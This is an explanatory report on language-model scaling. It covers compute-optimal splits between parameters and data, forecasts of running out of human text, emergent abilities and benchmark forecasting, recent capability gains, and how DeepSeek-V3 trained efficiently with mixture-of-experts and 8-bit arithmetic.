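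The even split between model size and data has so far held up better than Chinchilla's equation, which is an approximation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares the equation with two general-purpose statistical methods on the same recovered data and finds both more accurate. The best split calculated from one of them, a small neural network, was still close to equal. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another equation, which had about a third of the error of Chinchilla's when extrapolated to larger models on one collection of training runs.

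### DeepSeek's own scaling study

DeepSeek took up the same question in January 2024, in the DeepSeek-LLM study that used the relation C = M × D. Given the disputes over how to count parameters, it was sensible to measure models by operations per token (M), because laboratories pay for operations, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how many operations a model needs.

DeepSeek's researchers also found that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion, as Besiroglu and colleagues report, but that the best split depends on the quality of the data. With better data, a laboratory should use fewer tokens per parameter. *The DeepSeek Series* explains this with two collections of 100 billion tokens, one full of duplicates and spam and the other carefully chosen. A model can learn more from each token of the better collection, so a larger model can make use of it. In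 Chinchilla's equation, good data makes the data term smaller, so the model term becomes the larger source of loss and extra parameters help more.

Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that the dataset made no difference. They repeated part of their analysis on a large collection of web pages and on computer code, and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 for model size. But they varied the kind of text, which is a weak test of quality, so both findings can be true. If quality does matter, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter depends partly on DeepMind's text, and laboratories with cleaner data should expect a different ratio.

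This study is hard to reconcile with the later formula. DeepSeek's researchers had treated compute as the result of choosing a model and a dataset, not as a third factor. They had also found that the best number of parameters depends on data quality, which the formula omits. If the formula did come from DeepSeek, it simplified what the company already knew.

The DeepSeek-LLM models didn't follow a single ratio either. DeepSeek trained one with 67 billion parameters and another with 7 billion, both on 2 trillion tokens. That is 30 tokens per parameter for the larger model, fairly close to Chinchilla's ratio, but nearly 290 for the smaller one.

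### Training small models past the optimum

The smaller model got so much data because the compute-optimal split ignores the cost of running the model after training. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer to spend more on training a small model because it is cheaper to run. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) credits researchers behind Meta's Llama models with drawing attention to this trade-off.

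Meta's Llama 3 is an extreme case. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version, almost 100 times Chinchilla's ratio.

The corrected loss equation gives a rough estimate of when training a small model on more data saves compute overall. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train and has a predicted loss of 2.02. A compute-optimal model could reach that loss with 33 billion parameters and 660 billion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The small model takes more than five times as much compute to train, but it saves about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations on every token it processes in use. After roughly 12 trillion tokens, these savings equal the extra training compute. OpenAI reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, and at that rate 12 trillion tokens would take about three months.

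This calculation extends the equation to 30 times more tokens than Hoffmann and colleagues used, and it assumes that equal losses make the two models equally useful. It still shows why a company with a popular service would want a small model trained for a long time. The largest models are usually closer to the optimum, because training them is already so expensive that few developers can multiply the cost.

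Parameter counts have become a poor guide to how much compute was used to train a model. A newer model may be smaller than an older one but have used more.

### How much text there is

If data should grow as fast as model size, developers need enormous amounts of it. Hoffmann and colleagues projected in 2022 that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters about 216 trillion.

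In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared this demand with the supply of public text written by people. In a later version, with figures for 2024, they estimate that the web indexed by search engines holds about 510 trillion tokens (95% range: 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). They expect 10 to 40% of this text to be good enough for training after duplicates are removed. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the paper counts as worth up to five times as much data. These adjustments give an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

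The largest training sets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If that continued, developers would use the whole stock in a single training run between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. Training models on more tokens than the compute-optimal number would bring the date forward by about a year.

The uncertainty about the stock has a limited effect on the date. The top of the range for the indexed web is 16 times the bottom, but demand that multiplies by 2.4 each year grows 16-fold in a little over three years. The forecast depends more on whether developers keep increasing their datasets at that pace. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web text and a fourfold annual increase in pre-training compute. If model size and data grow in equal proportion, four times the compute requires twice the data, so the supply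 quickly falls behind.

Training could continue after new text ran out, but extra compute would bring smaller returns because it could reduce only the model term. How much this matters depends on how far the loss still is above the floor by then. A compute-optimal model trained on 400 trillion tokens would have about 20 trillion parameters, and the corrected equation puts its loss only 0.02 above the floor, which is less than the standard error of the floor itself. If the equation holds at that scale, text prediction would be nearly exhausted as a source of improvement when the text ran out. But 400 trillion tokens is almost a thousand times more than in any run used to fit the equation, and nobody knows which abilities would come from reducing the loss by the last few hundredths.

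### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much a model gains from training on the same text repeatedly in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained about 400 models, the largest with almost 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs (full passes through a dataset).

The largest model finished with a loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after a single epoch on 178 billion different ones. With more repetition the gains shrank. To describe this, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of tokens in Chinchilla's equation with an effective number:

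D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. R*, fitted at about 15, sets how quickly repeated text loses its value.

| Epochs | Worth this many epochs of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | about 16 |

The lower rows are too optimistic. In some runs with 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through training, which the formula cannot predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for repetition to Chinchilla's equation, so the predicted loss can also rise.

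Parameters also lose value when data is scarce, and according to Muennighoff and colleagues they lose it faster than repeated text does. With 25 billion different tokens and a fixed compute budget, a model with 27% fewer parameters and more training epochs reached a lower loss than the model Chinchilla's rule recommends. Adding computer code to the text helped as much as doubling the data, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

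These results remove the fear of an immediate data shortage, but they don't postpone Villalobos and colleagues' dates, which already account for training on repeated data.

### Limited data with plenty of compute

Kim and colleagues asked how a laboratory should train a model if it had a fixed amount of text but unlimited compute. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary methods, as they added parameters and epochs, the models eventually memorised the text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

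Part of the remedy was weight decay, an old technique that discourages memorisation by shrinking the parameters slightly at every update. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, and the team estimated that it would approach 3.43 with unlimited parameters.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still, probably because separately trained models pick up different patterns from the same text. Three 300-million-parameter models together beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. After adjusting the training of each model, the team estimated a limit of 3.27 for very many such models. The best method used both larger models and more of them, and ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match that method's limit. Running many models takes a lot of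 compute, but a single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage.

So compute can replace some data, but only if the training method changes too. Under ordinary training, more compute eventually made the models worse. Nobody knows how much of the gain would remain at large scale, since the experiments used 200 million tokens, about 75,000 times fewer than Meta used for Llama 3. Kim and colleagues found similar gains on somewhat larger datasets, and they predict from fitted curves that the advantage will persist. Even if it does, a fivefold saving in data would cover only about two years of growth in training sets at the rate Villalobos and colleagues measured.

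### Other sources of data

Paying people to write is not a solution at this scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing full-time would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social networks may contain a few quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy, and much of the text is poor. Images and video add less than one might expect. By a rough conversion, images add 300 trillion tokens and video adds 1,350 trillion.

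Text written by models, usually called synthetic data, is more promising because it has no obvious limit. At their reported 2024 rate, OpenAI's models alone produced about as many words in a year as Villalobos and colleagues estimate there are in all the high-quality text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. But a model trained on another model's output can lose the rarer features of human writing, and after several rounds of such training the text becomes uniform and unrealistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

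Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check the result. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games entirely by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned from computer-generated geometry problems. In such fields a laboratory can use compute to produce its own data, so it depends much less on human text. Villalobos and colleagues were unsure whether this would work for ordinary language, where there is often no reliable way to check the quality of new text.

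## From 2022: whether lower prediction error means more ability

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but AGI depends on what a system can do. For scale to lead to AGI, more compute has to lower loss, lower loss has to raise scores on tests of ability, and higher scores have to reflect general ability rather than skill at tests. The experiments from 2017 to 2022 give good evidence for the first step but much less for the other two. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU, although their predicted losses differed by only about 0.05. A developer could not have worked out from the loss equation whether to expect a gain of 1 point or 20.

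### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which a score did not improve smoothly as models grew. The paper defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. The score stays close to random guessing while compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then rises well above that level.

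| Ability | Model that first showed it | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Solving maths word problems better with a chain of thought than without | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

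The last row favours scale. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this task, and Brown and colleagues suspected its design was at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded without a major change of design, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. A smaller PaLM, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, scored far lower.

Emergence makes scaling harder to plan, because a laboratory cannot tell from its small models which abilities a large one will have. It also lets advocates of scale answer almost any failure by saying that the ability may appear in the next model. That answer carries little weight, since it applies equally to tasks that scale will never solve. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. They also warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that a model trained on better data might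 acquire it with less compute.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), at Stanford, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the scorer gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the model earns credit with probability

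p^L

Since p = e^(−loss), where the loss is measured on the answer, p rises smoothly as the loss falls smoothly. But p^L can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly. The same arithmetic applies to a task with ten steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
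| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

From the second row to the fourth, the number of correct steps rises by less than a fifth, but complete successes become more than five times as common. In the top row, the model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved steadily with model size. They then wrote many more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the cases that another researcher had labelled as emergent appeared under either exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, or multiple-choice grading,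 which gives credit only if the right option is the model's most probable one. The team also produced sudden "abilities" in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a scoring method with a sharp cutoff.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling in small models whose scores were flat. They thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, though, because jumps also appeared on many classification tasks, in which a model picks from a few set answers. Multiple-choice tests are harder for Schaeffer and colleagues to explain than arithmetic. A model's answer to one question can flip abruptly from wrong to right, but the questions on a test vary in difficulty, so one would expect them to flip at different scales and the overall score to rise gradually. *Small-Scale Experiments*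 (2026), which reviews the later work, concludes that a careful choice of score removes some but not all of the irregularity.

All-or-nothing scores are also often appropriate, because someone who needs a sum needs every digit to be right, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues give good reason to think that the underlying skill grows gradually, so developers could measure it in advance, but the model's usefulness can still change abruptly.

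### Forecasting scores from loss

If skill grows gradually, a laboratory should be able to forecast a large model's score from small ones. The usual method has two steps. Researchers first fit a curve from training compute to the loss on the test's correct answers, which is more relevant than the loss on general text. They then fit a second curve from that loss to accuracy. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the second curve as

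accuracy ≈ a × σ(b(L − l₀)) + c

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constant c is the score from guessing, a is the room for improvement above it, l₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and b sets the steepness. On a test with four options per question, c = 0.25. If a = 0.75, b = −5 and l₀ = 1, cutting the loss from 1.6 to 1.3 raises accuracy from 29% to 39%. Further cuts of the same size raise it to 63%, 86% and 96%. A laboratory whose models all have losses above 1.3 has seen only the flat start of the curve and will struggle to estimate where the steep part begins.

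Meta's report on Llama 3 used this method, going from compute to task loss and then from task loss to score, according to Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a version that fits both curves to small models that use about 1% of the target model's compute. It also notes that accurate forecasts must account for the wrong answers. A model may double the probability it gives to the right option and still choose a wrong one whose probability has tripled.

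Lourie and colleagues re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks and found only 18 (39%) where scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

Other results are more encouraging. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) fitted a curve from loss to accuracy for each of 14 popular benchmarks and reported low errors on all of them. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), logistic curves predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56 percentage points, compared with 1.99 for a neural network trained on the histories of other models.

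Part of the disagreement is about what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues required a close fit to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so they counted an S-shaped rise as a failure, even though the two-step method predicts one. The range of models also matters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while a group with a wider range of losses showed one. But neither point explains why models with lower loss scored worse on some tasks, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance which tasks those will be.

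A deeper problem is that the link from loss to ability is fairly strong within one dataset but unreliable between datasets. Lourie and colleagues used a test of conversational question answering to compare models trained on two collections of web text. Which collection looked better at a given loss depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or on computer code. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even if the model's size, design and tokens change.

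### Broad measures of ability

Combining many tests reduces the effect of some of each test's oddities. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. It found that a few underlying capabilities could account for the models' scores, and that families of models differed only in how efficiently they turned compute into those capabilities. Plotted against these capabilities, several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-curve that could be predicted from smaller models. Scores on simple tests also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

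Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number for ability. It uses a statistical method from school testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is σ(α(C − D)). Here C and D no longer stand for compute and data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use compute, so any relation between the index and compute is an empirical finding.

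Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that each tenfold increase in compute beyond 10²⁴ FLOP was associated with scores about 12 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On hard mathematics problems, a tenfold increase was associated with scores about 17 points higher, but with much more scatter.

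The most detailed analysis is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). It covers 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. With developer and release period held constant, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. Differences in compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all models. For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute.

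These percentages measure different things. The 32% relates to differences between models, while the higher figures are shares of a single top model's score and depend on the baseline. Mertens and colleagues count shared progress in methods only from 2023 onwards, so their calculation leaves out everything the field had learned before then. Their comparison of growth rates is more informative. They estimate that between the best model of 2022–23 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's model of February 2025, compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in method were worth a factor of 7.5. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about four-fifths of the combined growth. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is uncertain because OpenAI has not published its training compute.

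### Why correlation cannot isolate compute

A newer model is usually trained with more compute than an older one, but it also has better data, a better training procedure and more experienced developers. If all of these improve together, a chart of scores against compute makes the whole gain look like the effect of compute.

A rough calculation shows how large the error could be. According to Epoch AI, the best models without long reasoning gained about 6 ECI points a year from 2023 to early 2025. Suppose their training compute grew fourfold a year, the rate that Kim and colleagues cite for pre-training. Fourfold growth is 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so on the chart each tenfold increase in compute would appear to add 10 points. The chart would look the same if better data and methods had supplied half of the yearly gain, but a tenfold increase in compute would then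 add only 5 points.

Mertens and colleagues compare models from the same developer and period, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. A company may take more care over its largest model, which makes compute look more powerful than it is. It may also train a small model on a large one's answers, which makes compute look less powerful because the computation behind those answers isn't counted as the small model's. Even after these adjustments, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as effectively as those near the bottom.

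Comparing models that differ mainly in size gives better evidence of cause. The eight models in the GPT-3 study shared their data and basic design, and their average scores rose with size. Such experiments show that scale raises ability, but not how much of the progress since then came from scale.

### The gains of 2025 and 2026

Progress on the ECI sped up after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate since then at 14 points a year. Some of the early comparisons are hard to explain by pre-training scale.

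| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | January 2025 | 141.5 | 138.6–142.8 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |

R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, about a year's progress at the old rate, even though DeepSeek built both from the same pre-trained model. GPT-4.5, which Mertens and colleagues treat as the best model of its period, ranked below o3-mini on this broader measure. Parameters and pre-training tokens therefore cannot explain all the recent gains, though reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use compute.

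Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures. Those three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. The fourth, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The paper could not separate the causes of the faster progress, because reinforcement learning, written reasoning and the compute for running models all increased within a few months.

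The largest gains came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9%. The foundation's report that month, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two scores for the model: 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's working text, and 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. The model's parameters and training were the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference came from the software. People outside OpenAI also can't tell how much of the 62.7% came from scale, because the company credits its investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

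Large jumps on one test can also reflect modest general progress. Epoch AI estimates that a model needs about 13 extra ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a related set of puzzles, but about 35 to do the same on WeirdML, a machine-learning test. At 14 points a year, the first gain would take 11 months and the second would take two and a half years.

### From test scores to general ability

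The ECI assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that this is not strictly true. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the method predicted on a programming test and worse on one involving images. Even so, the single number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. The research group METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

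Epoch AI found that 5 extra ECI points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the index, it also multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor. Altman's logarithmic law would then hold for the index but not for the time horizon.

AI systems score lower on tests that resemble paid work than on the puzzles. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a system completes a freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, to a standard a client would accept. The best system scored 2.5% when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though the newer models also had better software around them. On long office projects built from emails, transcripts and data files, Fable 5 met every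 requirement in only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Under this report's definition of AGI, these results are evidence against the view that top benchmark scores already amount to AGI. They are weaker evidence about how far away AGI is, because most come from tests with all-or-nothing scoring. For example, if each office task had 20 independent requirements, a model with an 84% chance of meeting each one would complete about 3% of tasks. Raising that chance to 95% would increase the completion rate to about 36%.

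## December 2024 to January 2025: DeepSeek trains a strong model with less compute

In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. It matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model at the time, on most tests with about a tenth of the training compute. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) explained the methods in detail and put the training cost at $5.576 million.

Of these methods, only the mixture-of-experts design lowers C directly, by reducing the number of operations per token. Eight-bit arithmetic and better scheduling reduce the chip time per operation. Predicting several tokens at once lets the model learn more from the same text, and compressing the attention memory mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

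### Mixture of experts

Each transformer layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and usually holds most of the parameters. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced this network with 257 small ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. A router scores the other 256 by comparing the token's vector with a vector that represents each expert, then sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

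Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the 256 optional experts in each layer account for about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses only 3% of those 654 billion. Attention and the other parts that every token passes through bring the total to 37 billion active parameters.

A router can easily end up sending most tokens to a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but training then has to balance good predictions against an even load. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, it lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. In a trial with 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalty with this bonus raised the score on GSM8K,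 a set of school maths problems, from 70.7% to 74.5%, although MMLU fell by about a point. In smaller models, a penalty worked as well as the bonus if it applied to a whole batch of texts instead of to each text. The gain therefore seems to come from letting experts specialise, since a text about programming no longer has to use all of them evenly.

### Cheaper arithmetic and hidden communication

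Developers commonly train language models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in V3's training with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and in theory double the speed. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values. If a table contains one very large number, scaling the whole table to fit it can round many small numbers to zero. DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups so that a very large number affects only its own group.

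The chips also added up 8-bit products with too little precision. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. To reduce it, DeepSeek moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept attention, the router and a few other sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers. Making up the full 0.25% would take 5% more compute according to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, and nearly 20% more according to the corrected Chinchilla equation at Chinchilla's scale. Nearly doubling the speed of most of the arithmetic outweighs even the larger increase.

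The mixture-of-experts design saves operations but adds communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens had to travel to their experts and back in every layer. If DeepSeek had not addressed this, the communication would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's chip, the Nvidia H800, made the problem worse because it is a version of the H100 with slower links, made to comply with American export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the company's engineers, reports that the links between chips in the same machine carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

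DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that pairs the forward pass of one batch of text with the backward pass of another. While data for one batch is travelling, the chip computes on the other. The router also sends each token to no more than four machines. DeepSeek reports that, as a result, nearly all the communication happened while the chips were computing. If the chips had alternated between computing and communicating, the run could have taken up to twice as long.

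### Predicting two tokens and remembering less

During training, V3 predicted the next two tokens instead of only the next one, using a small extra module that DeepSeek can remove afterwards. In a trial on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 44.5% to 53.7%. The loss on general text hardly changed, falling from 0.658 to 0.657 bits per byte, a measure that allows fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. A scaling law fitted to this loss would have predicted almost none of the improvement. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so some of the gain may be luck, but most of the other tests improved as well.

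DeepSeek can also keep the module and use it to draft a second token at each step, which the main model then checks. The drafted token is right 85 to 90% of the time, so V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast.

Compressing the attention memory also helps mainly when the model is in use. As a model writes a reply, it stores a key and a value, two lists of numbers that attention needs, for every earlier token in every layer. With long texts, this store can limit speed more than the arithmetic does. V3 has 128 attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel, and storing all their keys and values would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576 numbers instead and reconstructs the rest from them. Across all layers, that comes to 70 kilobytes per token. Zhao and colleagues give 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs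 about 9 gigabytes, compared with about 66 for Llama.

### The cost of the training run

V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters as N, the usual formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Zhao and colleagues give a slightly higher figure of 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ in total, presumably because they count the attention operations that 6ND leaves out. If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, the run would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times the 6ND estimate.

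| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so pre-training took about 54 days. Each chip sustained some 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek states that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. Because the total is hours multiplied by a price, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of acquiring data. It probably also excludes the training of an internal R1-series model, which reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek used that model's answers to teach V3 mathematics and programming. Training an older model, V2.5, on the same kind of data raised its score on MATH-500, a mathematics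 test, from 74.6% to 83.2%.

So a company that already had the methods, the data and the people would pay roughly $5.576 million to repeat the final run with rented chips. The figure is a poor guide to the cost of getting to that point.

### Comparison with other models

The table compares the models before post-training. The compute figures multiply Zhao and colleagues' operations per token by the number of training tokens.

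| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 72 billion | 405 billion |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 72 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 18 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Loss on general text (bits per byte) | 0.548 | 0.638 | 0.542 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | 58.3% | 52.8% |
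| MATH | 61.6% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| TriviaQA | 82.9% | 71.9% | 82.7% |

Zhao and colleagues write that mixture-of-experts models need an order of magnitude less compute than dense models of similar ability. That is true when DeepSeek-V3 is compared with Llama, but Qwen2.5 used only about twice as much compute as V3. The size of the saving depends heavily on the dense model chosen for comparison, and Meta's Llama used a lot of compute for its scores.

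Llama also predicted general text slightly better than V3, although it did much worse at mathematics. A likely reason is that DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and programming in V3's training text. The tenfold saving therefore reflects the choice of data as well as the design. DeepSeek ran all these tests itself, under the same conditions for each model.

After post-training, V3 was competitive with the leading closed models. It scored 59.1% on the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 49.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It trailed Claude at repairing real software (42.0% against 50.8%) and GPT-4o on short factual questions in English (24.9% against 38.2%). OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training compute of these two models, so outsiders can't say how much less V3 used.

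### Which number is the model's size?

V3's 37 billion active parameters largely determine the cost of training it, and its total of 671 billion determines how much memory it needs. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Towards Greater Leverage*, from more than 300 training runs at the Chinese company Ant Group, that neither count is a reliable measure of a model's ability.

Tian and colleagues asked how much more compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss as a mixture-of-experts model. They held the operations per token constant and varied the total number of experts. At every budget they tried, the loss fell as they added experts, even when each token used only 0.8% of them. For a budget of 10²² FLOP and experts of nearly the best size, their fitted equation reduces to about

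advantage = (A + 0.016)^−0.65

where A is the share of experts that each token uses.

| Share of experts used | Dense compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 times |
| 10% | 4.0 times |
| 3.1% | 7.2 times |
| 0.8% | 11 times |
| Approaching zero | 14 times |

The last row supports the objection that a laboratory could inflate its score under the DeepSeek formula by adding experts that almost no tokens use. In the fitted equation, these experts help, but the benefit levels off. The exact limit is uncertain because every row is extrapolated from runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the last row is also for a sparser model than any Tian and colleagues tested.

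To test the equation, Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used more than seven times as much compute. Their final losses differed by only about 0.01, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 across all tests, compared with 44.0 for the dense model. In this case, the sparse model performed as well overall as a dense model whose size was well above the sparse model's active parameter count and well below its total. But the sparse model did worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, scoring 35.7% to the dense model's 48.0%.

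The fitted advantage grows with the training budget. For a design like V3's and a run of its size, the equation predicts an advantage of roughly 10 to 12, which would make V3 equivalent to a dense model of about 370 to 440 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B lies within that range, and its loss on general text was almost the same as V3's. This agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because V3's run was about 10,000 times larger than the largest runs used to fit the equation, and DeepSeek and Meta used different data.

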